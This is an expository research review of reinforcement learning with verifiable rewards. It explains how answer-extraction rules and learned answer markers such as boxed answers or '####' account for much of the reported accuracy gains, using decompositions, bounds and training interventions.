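# Format learning and apparent accuracy gains in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

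## How a program reads and rewards a model's answer

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a computer program can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model writes a response, the program checks the answer in it, and training makes responses that pass the check more probable. Researchers usually measure the effect by comparing the model's accuracy on a set of test problems before and after training. Accuracy often rises steeply, but the rise has more than one possible cause, because the program has to find an answer in the model's text before it can check it. A model that learns to put its answer where the program searches, which is called format learning, will score higher even if it solves no more problems than before.

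### The model before and during RLVR

A language model starts as a pretrained base model. Its developers train it on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word), so it continues whatever text it receives. A base model may well solve an arithmetic problem, since its training text contains many worked solutions, but it may also invent a new problem or repeat itself until it reaches the tester's length limit. An instruction-tuned model has had further training on requests paired with suitable replies, so it tends to answer the question and stop.

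RLVR can begin from a base model or from one that has already had further training. The model at the start of RLVR is called the starting model. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first training it to imitate sample solutions. *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open models, applied RLVR last, after the model had learned from sample replies and from comparisons between better and worse ones.

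*Tulu 3* also gave RLVR its name. Reinforcement learning for chat models had mostly relied on a reward model, a second network that learns from human judgements to predict which response people would prefer. *Tulu 3* replaced it with a verification function, a deterministic program that returns a fixed positive reward for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to maximise the average reward, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model's earlier behaviour. The model learns from its own attempts and their rewards, without being shown correct solutions, so a great deal depends on how the program calculates each reward.

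### One problem, from prompt to reward

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, and 16 people share them equally. She bakes 96 cookies in total, so each person gets 96 divided by 16, or 6. The answer key holds the number 6.

Every question reaches the model inside a prompt template, which is fixed text that specifies what kind of response to give. DeepSeek-AI's template describes a conversation in which an assistant first reasons and then answers, and it names the tags that must enclose each part. The template in *Guided-RLVR* (2026) is stricter. It lists four numbered rules, one of which requires the final numerical answer to appear between a pair of answer tags, and it includes a skeleton response for the model to copy.

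Tags like these are answer markers, text that a program uses to find the final answer. Another marker is a row of four hash signs, `####`, with the answer after it. The most common marker in mathematics is `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a frame around its contents. Its popularity owes much to *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021). Every reference solution in that dataset ends with a boxed answer, so that a program could extract the answer and compare it with the key, however long or varied the working. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes this kind of check as the ordinary form of RLVR, with a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

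The answer extractor is the program that finds the answer in a model's response. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes one that is only a few lines long. It returns the contents of the last box in the response. If there is no box, it searches for "final answer" or "answer" and returns what follows, but only if a colon or an equals sign comes directly after those words. It therefore extracts 6 from "Answer: 6" but nothing from "the answer is 6". Bista calls this kind of checking simple but brittle.

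Comparison with the key comes next, and it has strictness of its own. Bista's function demands that the two strings be identical, so a box containing "6 cookies" would fail against a key of "6". The rules that Hendrycks and colleagues wrote are more forgiving: they ignore spaces, allow units to be present or absent, and treat 0.5 and 1/2 as the same number. Writing E(y) for whatever the extractor returns from a response y, and a for the key, the reward is

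r(y) = 1 if E(y) matches a, and r(y) = 0 otherwise.

An empty E(y) matches no key, so it counts as an error and earns 0. If problems with an empty E(y) were dropped from the count instead, an extractor could raise its accuracy by skipping the hard ones, as Lyu (2026) points out in *Same Answer, New Box*.

"Correct" here means only that the answer matches the key. Cobbe and colleagues note that some solutions reach the right number by faulty reasoning, and a check on the final answer accepts these. The key can also be wrong. In another of the sample problems in their paper, three people drink 3 cans of soda each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5, from a supply of 36. That leaves 14 cans, but the printed solution adds a stray 3 to the number drunk and arrives at 11, so a model that answers 14 scores 0. Such errors are rare (the paper estimates that fewer than 2% of the problems contain serious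 ones), and they affect a model in the same way before and after training. Errors in finding the answer affect it differently before and after if training changes where the model writes the answer.

### Unread answers and missing answers

Suppose the template asks for a boxed answer and a model responds to the cookie problem three times. The table shows the end of each response and how two kinds of scorer grade it.

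| End of the response | Scorer that reads only the box | Scorer that falls back on the last number |
|---|---|---|
| "96 ÷ 16 = 6. The final answer is `\boxed{6}`." | finds 6, scores 1 | finds 6, scores 1 |
| "96 ÷ 16 = 6, so each person eats 6 cookies." | finds nothing, scores 0 | finds 6, scores 1 |
| "8 dozen is 8 × 12 = 96 cookies. Now we share the 96" | finds nothing, scores 0 | finds 96, scores 0 |

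The response that ends with "each person eats 6 cookies" has an unread answer. It states a final answer, in this case a correct one, but the box-only extractor does not find it. The response that breaks off after "share the 96" has a missing answer. It never states a final answer, either because the model reached its length limit or because it went off topic. The box-only scorer gives both responses 0, the same score as a boxed wrong answer.

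An answer that the extractor fails to read gets the same score as a missing answer, but only the unread answer can be recovered by a better extractor. This requires only the stored text and no change to the model, and a person reading the response would see that the problem was solved. If training moves answers from sentences into boxes, measured accuracy rises while the answers stay the same. If training gets the model to finish responses it used to leave incomplete, users do receive something new. The model's reasoning may not have improved, though, because it may already have been able to do the arithmetic and only failed to state a final answer.

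Both failures occur in real models. Lyu gave a multiple-choice science question about a runner's average speed to Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter base model from the openly available Qwen2.5 family, and to a version that other researchers had trained with RLVR. The base model ended with a sentence naming option B, and the trained model put B in a box. Both answers were correct, but an extractor that reads only boxes credited only the trained model. With the smaller base model Qwen2.5-1.5B, nearly all responses ran to Lyu's limit of 2,048 tokens, a problem that a more generous extractor could not fix.

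Some responses neither clearly commit to an answer nor clearly lack one. For *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) had two annotators read 625 responses and record which answer, if any, each response committed to. Besides "clear answer" and "no answer", the annotators needed labels for ambiguous commitments and for responses whose stated answers contradicted one another.

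Training can also treat the two failures differently even when a test does not. *Tulu 3* gave 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 10 for any response that did not end properly, so an unfinished response scored lower than a finished but wrong one. DeepSeek-AI added a separate format reward, weighted equally with the accuracy reward, for enclosing the reasoning in the required tags.

### Strict and lenient scorers

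A strict scorer counts a correct answer only if it carries the required marker, while a lenient scorer also accepts a correct answer stated elsewhere in the response. On GSM8K, Chang and colleagues use a strict scorer that takes the first number it can parse after `####`. Their lenient scorer does the same, but falls back on the last number in the response if it can't parse a number after `####`.

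The fallback is a guess that can mark a correct response wrong or an unfinished one right. If the model had written "6 cookies each, shared among 16", the lenient scorer would have picked up 16 instead of 6. In the response that breaks off, it picks up 96, which is a step in the working; on another problem, such a number might match the answer key by luck. The extraction rate, the share of responses in which an extractor finds an answer, can mislead for the same reason. Two of the three responses in the table give an answer, but the box-only extractor finds an answer in one and the extractor that falls back on the last number finds one in all three. A lenient score is still usually a better estimate of how many problems a model solved than a box-only score.

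Answer checking can be more or less strict in training than in testing. For GSM8K problems, the verifier in *Tulu 3* took the final number in the response and required no marker. RLVR with such a verifier puts much less direct pressure on the model to use a particular marker than RLVR that rewards only boxed answers.

### From rewards to a changed model

Many of the experiments on format learning use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question, the model writes a group of responses and the verifier scores them all. GRPO then gives each response an advantage, A = (r − mean) / standard deviation, where r is the response's reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, within limits on how far a single update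 may go. If a fourth response that boxes a wrong number is added to the three responses to the cookie problem, strict scoring gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The boxed correct response receives an advantage of about +1.73, and each of the others receives about −0.58, including the one that gives the correct answer, 6, in a sentence. Comparing responses within the group replaces the second network, often as large as the model, that older methods train to estimate the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question, DeepSeek-AI 16, and Chang and colleagues 8. If every response in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the group contributes nothing to learning. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened in 28 to 45% of training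 batches on mathematics problems.

Two sets of math problems recur in this research. GSM8K has about 8,500 problems, roughly 7,500 for training and the rest for testing, and each takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. MATH-500 is harder and consists of 500 problems from the high-school competition collection of Hendrycks and colleagues. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) moved 4,500 of that collection's 5,000 test problems into its training set to get more training data, and kept the other 500, chosen at random, for evaluation. The usual measure on both sets is single-attempt accuracy, often called pass@1, which is the percentage of problems a model gets right with one response to each.

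RLVR papers can report very large gains on this measure. DeepSeek-AI's model rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training on AIME 2024, a demanding mathematics competition. An accuracy curve alone doesn't show how much of such a rise comes from new solutions, from answers that have become readable to the scorer, or from responses that now finish. The split can be very uneven in a small model. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model with 1.5 billion parameters, for 100 steps of GRPO on GSM8K. Its accuracy rose from 11.1% to 75.4% under the strict scorer, but by only 4.6 points under the lenient scorer on the same responses. This result can't be extended to DeepSeek-AI's far larger model, which had a different starting point, a different test and a much longer training run. But it does mean that a steep early rise in accuracy can't count as evidence of better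 reasoning until someone has checked how much of it comes from a change in how the model reports its answers.

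## Splitting an accuracy gain into format and answers

Researchers can estimate how much of a model's accuracy gain from RLVR comes from format by using saved responses from before and after training, without retraining the model. One method is to count how many responses the extractor could read. Another is to regrade the same responses with a more lenient scorer. Both use simple algebra that holds whatever the model has learned, so the algebra alone can't explain why a score rose. Chang and colleagues therefore also changed the reward, the marker and the training examples to see which changes made the gain disappear.

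### Extraction rate times accuracy

Write q for the extraction rate and u for the accuracy among the responses in which the extractor found something. Since unread and missing answers score 0, strict accuracy S is

S = q × u.

If an extractor extracts answers from 80 of 100 responses and 60 of those answers are right, the extraction rate q is 0.8, the accuracy among extracted answers u is 0.75, and the overall score S is 0.6. Raising q to 1 with u unchanged would increase S to 0.75.

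Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct comes close to this pure case in the experiments of Chang and colleagues. Before RLVR on GSM8K with `####` as the marker, the strict extractor read 1,109 of the model's 1,319 test responses, and 1,025 of those were correct. That makes q 84.1%, u 92.4% and S 77.7%. After 100 training steps, it read 1,315 responses, of which 1,208 were correct, so q rose to 99.7% and S to 91.6%, while u fell slightly to 91.9%. The higher extraction rate accounts for the whole gain of 13.9 points in S. Of the 210 responses that the extractor couldn't read at the start, 150 had an answer after the `####` but with a currency symbol in front of the number, so much of what the model learned may have been just to leave out that symbol.

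The value of u depends partly on which responses carry the trained marker, so a change in u does not necessarily reflect a change in the model's ability. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a short RLVR run on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct raised q, the share of responses with the marker, from 9.2% to 53.3%, and strict accuracy from 5.0% to 17.5%. Dividing strict accuracy by q shows that u fell from 54% to 33%. Lenient accuracy moved much less, so the model had probably not become worse at mathematics. More likely, the few responses that carried the marker at the start were unusually good, and u fell as ordinary responses began to carry it too. After 2,000 more training steps, the strict and lenient scores met at 40.8%, and u nearly equaled the model's overall accuracy because 98.3% of responses carried the marker.

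How the gain divides between q and u depends on which is changed first. In the short run, strict accuracy rose by 12.5 points. If q (the extraction rate) changes first, it accounts for +24.0 points and u for −11.5. If u changes first, the figures are +14.5 for q and −2.0 for u. Both pairs add up to 12.5, and the data give no reason to prefer either.

### A lower bound from strict scores

u is a poor measure of ability, but it can still serve as an upper bound on it. Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues used it this way in *Learning on the Job* (2025) to check some very large gains. Their method searches a pool of about 265,000 practice problems for ones that resemble the test problems, and trains the model on 1,000 of these with GRPO. Their reward also penalised answers that the extractor couldn't read, so they needed to know how much of the gain came from format.

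Let C be the probability that the model's reasoning reaches the correct answer, readable or not, with 0 for the starting model and 1 for the trained one. A strict scorer can miss correct answers but should not invent them, so C₁ is at least S₁. For the starting model the argument needs a limit in the other direction, and this takes an assumption: a readable response is at least as likely to be correct as the average response. Then C₀ is at most u₀, which equals S₀/q₀, and

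C₁ − C₀ ≥ S₁ − S₀/q₀.

Hübotter and colleagues call the left-hand side the latent improvement. The bound favours the starting model by assuming that its unreadable responses are correct as often as its readable ones, while counting the trained model's unreadable responses as incorrect. The table gives their results for Qwen3-8B, in per cent and percentage points. GPQA-Diamond has multiple-choice science questions, and the last three benchmarks test programming.

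| Test | Before | After | Gain | Lower bound on latent improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 21.7 | 50.8 | 29.2 | 21.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 23.3 | 41.7 | 18.3 | 15.3 |
| MATH-500 | 69.6 | 85.1 | 15.6 | 6.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 49.1 | 58.4 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| Codeforces | 20.9 | 33.4 | 12.5 | 7.0 |
| CodeElo | 13.7 | 29.3 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 20.6 | 27.3 | 6.7 | 5.5 |

On average, the bound is 11.3 of the 15.3 points gained, so if the assumption holds, format explains at most about a quarter of this model's gain. The proportion varies widely between tests, and on MATH-500 the bound is well under half of the gain. The reported accuracies after training are the highest smoothed test scores that each run reached, so both they and the bound are slightly inflated.

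The extractor has to be strict for this to work. If it fell back to the last number in a response, q₀ would move towards 1 and the bound would approach the raw gain. Hübotter and colleagues therefore extract answers only from the box in mathematics and the code block in programming.

The bound can also be too loose to be useful. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which is smaller but stronger on most of these tests, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 52.5% to 60.0%, but the bound was −26.3. These figures imply that only about 61% of the starting model's responses were readable, and that about 86% of those were correct. The tests counted any response cut off at the 8,192-token limit as unreadable. If the model finished the easier problems and reached the limit on the harder ones, 86% is far too high an estimate of what it could do on the whole test. A negative bound means only that the strict scores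 can't rule out a decline in reasoning, and isn't evidence of one. The same is true of the GSM8K run of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where the formula gives 91.6 − 92.4, or −0.8.

### Two scorers on the same responses

A lenient scorer replaces the assumption about unread answers with an attempt to read them. Write L for lenient accuracy and G for the gap between the scorers, L − S. Since S = L − G both before and after training, subtracting one from the other gives

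S₁ − S₀ = (G₀ − G₁) + (L₁ − L₀).

The left-hand side is the reported gain under the strict scorer. The first term on the right is the format gain, the part that disappears when a scorer that accepts answers in either form is applied to the same responses. The second term is the lenient gain. If the lenient scorer agrees with the strict one whenever the strict one finds an answer, the gap between their scores comes only from responses where the strict extractor found nothing and the fallback found the correct number. Chang and colleagues' lenient scorer meets this condition by construction.

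The two terms of the equation differ most in their Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct run. Before training, the model's lenient accuracy was 70.7%, which is 59.7 points above its strict accuracy. After training the two scorers agreed, so 59.7 points of the 64.3-point gain in strict accuracy are format gain and only 4.6 are lenient gain. The table compares this run with the other models they trained in the same way, including two from outside the Qwen family, SmolLM2 and OLMo-2.

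| Model | Strict accuracy before | Strict accuracy after | Strict gain | Format gain | Lenient gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 11.1 | 75.4 | 64.3 | 59.7 | 4.6 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct | 10.2 | 41.5 | 31.3 | 26.2 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.7 | 91.6 | 13.9 | 14.1 | −0.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, run 1 | 65.6 | 85.4 | 19.9 | 15.8 | 4.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, run 2 | 65.6 | 85.1 | 19.5 | 15.8 | 3.7 |
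| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, run 3 | 65.6 | 86.1 | 20.5 | 15.8 | 4.7 |

Format makes up 93% of the strict gain for the small Qwen model, 84% for SmolLM2, between 77% and 81% for OLMo-2, and all of it for the larger Qwen model, Qwen2.5-7B. Every model except Qwen2.5-7B still gains a few points under lenient scoring. Math-Verify, an open-source program that looks for a mathematical answer anywhere in the response, gave similar gains of 3.9 points for the small Qwen model, 4.1 for SmolLM2, 3.5 to 4.4 for OLMo-2 and 0.0 for Qwen2.5-7B. The 95% intervals for these gains exclude zero for every model except Qwen2.5-7B. They account for variation in the choice of test problems but not for variation between training runs.

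The format gain depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. When Chang and colleagues rephrased it, the small Qwen model's strict score before RLVR rose from 11.1% to 54.4%, while its lenient score stayed at 70.7%. A prompt with one worked example gave a strict score of 55.5%. RLVR then added 20.1 points with the rephrased prompt and 16.8 with the worked example, compared with 64.3 under the original prompt. Nearly all of this reduction was in the format gain, and lenient gains of 3.9 and 3.6 points remained. For SmolLM2, the lenient gain also mostly disappeared, falling from 5.2 points to 1.0 with the rephrased prompt and 1.4 with the worked example, and the Math-Verify intervals for these two comparisons include zero. SmolLM2 reached a lenient score of 42.5% with one worked example and no RLVR, and 42.9% after training under the original prompt. A clearer prompt may therefore have been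 enough to produce a good part of SmolLM2's apparent improvement in answers.

The two scorers can give very different results on easy problems. Before training, the lenient scorer marked 98.4% of the small Qwen model's answers to 500 newly generated arithmetic expressions correct, while the strict scorer marked 1.0% correct. After training, both marked 98.8% correct. The model always chose its most probable next token in these tests.

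The same artefact can make RLVR appear to let a model solve new problems. Chang and colleagues drew 256 responses to every GSM8K question from the small Qwen model and counted a question as solved if at least one response was right. Under the strict scorer, 49 questions became solved after training and 5 were no longer solved, a difference far too large to be due to chance. When the same responses were graded with the lenient scorer, 5 questions were gained and 10 lost, a difference that chance could easily produce.

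Format learning can add little when the starting model already uses the marker. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct boxed its answer in 89.4% of its MATH-500 responses before any RLVR, and the strict and lenient scorers differed by 0.2 points. Three RLVR runs on mathematics problems with boxed answers then raised strict accuracy by 2.2, 1.4 and 0.0 points and lenient accuracy by 2.2, 1.4 and 0.4. Format's share of the gain varies just as widely among models released by other groups. On multiple-choice tests, Lyu puts it at 82% for four 7B models and about 2% for a 32B model.

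### From accounting to cause

The equation would balance for any two sets of responses, even from two unrelated models, so it doesn't show what the starting model would have scored if it had learned only the marker. Training changes the whole response, and a model that learns to end with a clear final line may also write its working differently. The subtraction therefore doesn't establish that format caused 93% of the gain.

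Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, encountered this limit while studying models that revise their own answers without training. They split the change in accuracy exactly into three parts: the change among pairs where both the original and revised answers are readable, the correct answers that became readable, and the correct answers that became unreadable. Because revision affects which pairs are readable, those pairs are not a fair sample of all problems, and the change among them may not reflect the effect on reasoning alone. To get causal evidence, Chen and colleagues kept the models' existing reasoning and forced it to end in a readable answer. Across 14 combinations of model and task, this closed a median of 71% of the gap between the total change and the change among readable pairs.

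Chang and colleagues removed the marker from the RLVR training reward, so that a correct answer earned the reward wherever it appeared. The strict scorer at test time still required `####`. The small Qwen model's strict gain fell from 62.7 points to 7.3 on average over three runs, though single runs ranged from a loss of 10.4 to a gain of 21.9. SmolLM2's fell from 31.2 points to −0.8 over two runs. So in these two models, most of the strict gain depends on rewarding the marker. The reverse intervention is to reward any readable answer, right or wrong, and *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that this alone can raise accuracy considerably.

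They then asked for and rewarded the marker `\boxed{}` instead of `####`. The small Qwen model gained 69.1 points with `####` and 6.9 with the box, and two repetitions gave almost the same ratio. Final accuracy was about 76% with either marker, but before training the model scored about 7% when asked for `####` and 69% when asked for a box, which it already tended to use. Replacing GRPO with another training algorithm, Reinforce++, produced the same pattern.

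SmolLM2, by contrast, gained about as much with `####` (29.6 points) as with the box (30.6 points). Its starting model did not usually use either marker. In a related test, it followed a request for `####` on 29% of problems and a request for a box on 17%. The gain therefore seems to depend on how unfamiliar the rewarded marker is to the model, rather than on anything particular to `####`.

The cleanest intervention uses no reinforcement learning. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 7,377 worked solutions, with the final answer marked by `####` for one copy and by a box for the other. The two sets of solutions were byte-identical up to that marker, and the training prompts contained only the question. They measured preference as the model's strict accuracy when asked for `####` minus its strict accuracy when asked for a box. The starting model scored −55.9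 points. The copy trained on `####` moved to +53.5, while the copy trained on boxes stayed at −55.4. In the first of three runs, the `####` copy never produced a correct boxed answer when asked for a box, although the lenient scorer marked 56% of those responses correct. The `####` copy learned its marker even though both copies became worse at the problems, with lenient accuracy falling from 70% to about 55%.

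Du and colleagues instead changed the model's internal state. They identified activation patterns that RLVR had strengthened and added them to the starting model as it wrote. Most of these patterns were tied to arithmetic operators, breaks between steps and the delimiters around formulas. Strict accuracy rose from 5.0% to 19.2% and use of the marker from 9.2% to 60.0%, slightly above what their short RLVR run achieved. Lenient accuracy changed only modestly. Adding random patterns of the same kind produced no such peak.

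Longer training can change the split between format and answers. When Chang and colleagues extended a run of the small Qwen model from 100 steps to 300, the lenient gain grew from 1.7 to 5.2 points, but swapping the marker still removed 88% of the strict gain.

### A learned marker against a new request

If RLVR teaches a model to prefer one answer marker, the model may fail to use another when a user asks for it. Chang and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K with boxed answers, then asking it to put its answer after `####`. They counted a response as compliant if it gave an answer there, whether or not the answer was correct. Before this training, the model complied in 95.5% of cases. They trained it five times with different random seeds. Compliance fell in four runs, by 35.3, 69.8, 35.9 and 74.4 percentage points, and rose by 2.5 points in the other.

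The models in the four failing runs still stated answers. Nearly all their responses without the requested marker contained a box instead (980 of 981 in one run). When the authors reworded the request in two other ways, the same four runs got worse and the same one improved. Five runs are too few to estimate how often this happens, and the authors don't know why one run didn't show the loss. But they had chosen the last two seeds in advance, and both showed it.

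This is a format gain with its sign reversed. In the first of these runs, strict accuracy under the `####` request fell from 77.7% to 56.4%, and a tester with only that score would conclude that RLVR had damaged the model's arithmetic. A matching set of five models was also trained with `####`, and all ten models were graded under both requests. Summed over the two requests, a mismatch between the trained and requested markers lowered strict accuracy by 42.7 points on average. Under Math-Verify, which accepts either marker, the mismatch had almost no effect (−0.2 points).

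RLVR with one format does not always reduce a model's compliance with requests for another. Before RLVR, OLMo-2 followed requests for JSON and XML more than 97% of the time. In three pairs of runs, RLVR with one of these formats never reduced its compliance with requests for the other.

### When the scorer credits the wrong number

This section has so far treated the lenient scorer's results as correct, but that scorer also makes mistakes. Among the 256 responses per question from the small Qwen model, Chang and colleagues found cases where a correct final answer was followed by a number copied from the question. A scorer that always takes the last number marks these responses wrong. Another response ended in an unfinished expression whose last constant happened to match the answer key. Math-Verify once extracted 3 from a response whose stated answer was −3.5 and marked it correct.

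Errors like these distort a measured gain only if they change during training. Let H be the share of responses whose committed answer, meaning the final answer given, is correct, and let b be the scorer's bias, the share of responses it wrongly credits minus the share it wrongly fails. The measured accuracy is H + b, so the measured gain differs from the true gain by b₁ − b₀, the bias after training minus the bias before. The bias changed for SmolLM2 on the arithmetic expressions. On the same responses, its lenient score rose by 16.8 points and its Math-Verify score by 5.9. Most of that difference comes from the starting model, for which the two scores differed by more than 11 points.

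Training can also cause a model to write a different answer after the marker from the one it derived. Chang and colleagues tested versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that had learned to use `####` on GSM8K, where nearly every answer is a plain whole number. The test was MATH-500, where many answers are not. In the first run, 67 of the 500 responses had the correct answer in a box and a wrong one after the marker. One derived −50, boxed it, and then wrote 50 after `####`. Another turned the complex number 6 + 9i into 69. The model had learned to put bare digits after `####`, whatever the answer was. On the 180 problems whose answers are something other than a non-negative whole number, the starting model gave 87 correct answers after the marker and the trained model gave 13. Over three runs, the strict score on the full test changed by −1.2, +11.0 and +15.8 points, while the Math-Verify score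 fell by 6.8, 11.0 and 8.2 points.

When scoring programs disagree in this way, people need to read the responses. The annotators who labelled the 625 responses recorded the answer each one committed to before seeing the answer key, and did not know which model had written the response. Chang and colleagues deliberately included responses on which the programs disagreed, then weighted the results to represent the full tests. Where it remained unclear which answer a response committed to, they counted the response first as wrong and then as right, which gives a range instead of a single estimate.

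| Model and test | Strict gain | Gain in correct committed answers | 95% interval for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, GSM8K | 64.3 | 2.1 to 4.8 | −27.2 to 30.4 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, GSM8K | 31.3 | 2.4 to 9.8 | −20.1 to 24.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 8.5 | −9.7 to −6.6 | −33.4 to 6.3 |

In all three rows, the strict gain is larger than the human-judged gain, and the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. For the small Qwen model, that interval runs from 33.9 to 91.5 points, and even the lower end is more than half the strict gain. On MATH-500, the best estimate is that human-judged accuracy fell while the strict score rose, although the interval also includes a real improvement.

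The intervals are wide because the annotators read only 61 to 106 responses from each version of a model, and because the cautious method used to calculate the intervals makes all the bounds hold at once. Every interval for the gain in committed answers includes zero, but this does not show that the gain is zero. The lenient gains of 4.6 and 5.2 points on GSM8K fall inside the annotators' estimated ranges, which supports them only weakly. For the small Qwen model, the interval runs from a loss of 27 points to a gain of 30, which is too wide to confirm or exclude an improvement of 4.6.

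## Why the answer format is learned in the first training steps

In the GSM8K runs of Chang and colleagues, 100 steps of GRPO switched a small model almost completely to a new answer marker but raised its accuracy under lenient grading by only 4.6 points. A response earned a reward only if it was both correct and readable by the grader, so the reward did not favour learning the format over learning to solve the problems. The imbalance comes from how GRPO turns these rewards into updates.

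### One group of eight responses

Suppose a model responds to the cookie problem eight times. Six responses arrive at the right answer, 6, but only one of them puts it in a box, and the other five state it in a sentence. The remaining two are wrong and have no box either. An extractor that reads only boxes gives one reward of 1 and seven of 0, so the success rate p in this group is 1/8. For rewards of 0 and 1, *Goldilocks RL* (2026) writes the GRPO advantage as

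A = (r − p) / √(p(1 − p)).

The square root is about 0.331, so the boxed response gets 0.875 / 0.331, or +2.65, and each of the other seven gets −0.125 / 0.331, or −0.38.

The update therefore penalizes five correct responses as heavily as the two wrong ones. It also penalizes the correct responses' reasoning, because GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. *GDEPO* (2026) proves that a correct response can get a negative advantage when the reward includes terms besides correctness. A strict answer extractor has the same effect even when the reward has only one term.

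The model does not unlearn the arithmetic, though. The step 96 ÷ 16 = 6 occurs in all six correct responses, whose advantages add up to 2.65 − 5 × 0.38, or about +0.76. The box occurs in one response, with an advantage of +2.65, so its total is about 3.5 times that of the correct step. This comparison is rough, since the effect on a token also depends on how probable it already was.

Once most responses have a box, correctness matters more than format. In a later group of eight, for example, seven responses might have a box and six might be right, including the one without a box. The five that are both boxed and right earn the reward, with an advantage of +0.77 each. The two boxed wrong answers and the unboxed right one get −1.29 each. The advantages sum to +1.29 over the boxed responses and +2.58 over the right ones, so training reinforces correctness twice as strongly as format.

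### Two probabilities and their slopes

A simple model of the reward gives the same ratios. If a response is readable with probability q and, independently, correct with probability u, the expected reward is J = qu.

Training adjusts the scores from which a network computes its probabilities, so the natural variable is the log-odds z = ln(q / (1 − q)), which can take any value. Since dq/dz = q(1 − q), the slope of the expected reward is

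dJ/dz = uq(1 − q).

The same steps give qu(1 − u) for the slope in the log-odds of u. Dividing the slope for q by the slope for u leaves (1 − q) / (1 − u), so the slope for u is steeper whenever the model solves problems more often than it writes readable answers. GRPO's division by the standard deviation scales both slopes equally and doesn't change their ratio. The table shows both slopes for a model that solves three problems in four.

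| Probability of a readable answer, q | Slope for format, uq(1 − q) | Slope for correctness, qu(1 − u) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| 0.125 | 0.082 | 0.023 |
| 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.094 |
| 0.75 | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| 0.95 | 0.036 | 0.178 |
| 0.99 | 0.007 | 0.186 |

The slope's direction matters as well as its size. The slope uq(1 − q) is positive on every problem for which u is above zero, so training on any problem that the model can sometimes solve makes the marker more likely. Updates towards particular answers don't add up in this way, because a 6 after the equals sign is right for the cookie problem and wrong for most others. Some habits that raise u, such as writing out each step, also help across many problems, but few help as uniformly as the box. As q nears 1, the slope goes to zero, and format learning stops even if training continues for thousands of steps.

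*Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) has a more general version, in which a model selects a reasoning pattern before answering, and each pattern has its own success rate. If the two patterns are "answer in a box" and "answer in a sentence", with success rates s₁ and s₂, the slope for the box becomes q(1 − q)(s₁ − s₂). A box-only extractor sets s₂ to zero. A verifier that credits both patterns equally makes the difference zero, so training no longer favours the box. Chang and colleagues saw roughly this when they removed the marker from the training reward and most of the small Qwen model's strict gain disappeared.

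In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) came close to directly testing whether models learn format before they improve at the task. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a verifier deliberately designed to give 0 to correct answers in responses that used `\[`, the command that opens a displayed formula. Models trained with an accurate verifier use that command often, so this reward discouraged a formatting habit. The models first dropped the habit and then improved at the sums. They reached about the same true accuracy as models trained with an accurate verifier, but took longer to get there.

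### Where the simple model fails

At very low q the slope is positive but tiny, and in practice it may be zero. With q at 0.01 and u at 0.75, a group of eight contains a readable correct answer only about 6% of the time, and the other groups contribute nothing to the gradient. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves more generally that if the rewards for a prompt hardly vary, its expected gradient is close to zero, whatever the average reward is. Fast format learning therefore needs a starting model that already uses the marker sometimes. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which covers ten base models from several families, reports that format rules in the reward can hinder exploration and lower final performance in models that struggle with the format at first.

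Independence is the weakest assumption. Models may use the marker more on problems they find easy, and changing the last line of a response that reaches the length limit would not make it readable. The equations also assume that a step in the log-odds of u is as hard to achieve as a step in the log-odds of q. A network can probably learn one closing phrase with a much smaller change to its parameters than it needs to solve more kinds of problem. If so, the equations understate format's head start.

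### One set of features for every checkpoint

Comparing scores before and after training can't establish when the format changed, so Du and colleagues tracked the change inside Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with a sparse autoencoder. At each token, every layer of this model produces a vector of 1,536 numbers, which seldom mean anything individually. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much smaller network that learns to rebuild these vectors from a longer list of features, using only a few at a time. This one had 12,288 features and could use at most 32 at once. Each feature is a fixed direction in the space of vectors, and its strength varies from token to token. Because so few features can be active together, many come to match something a person can recognise, such as a line break or a plus sign.

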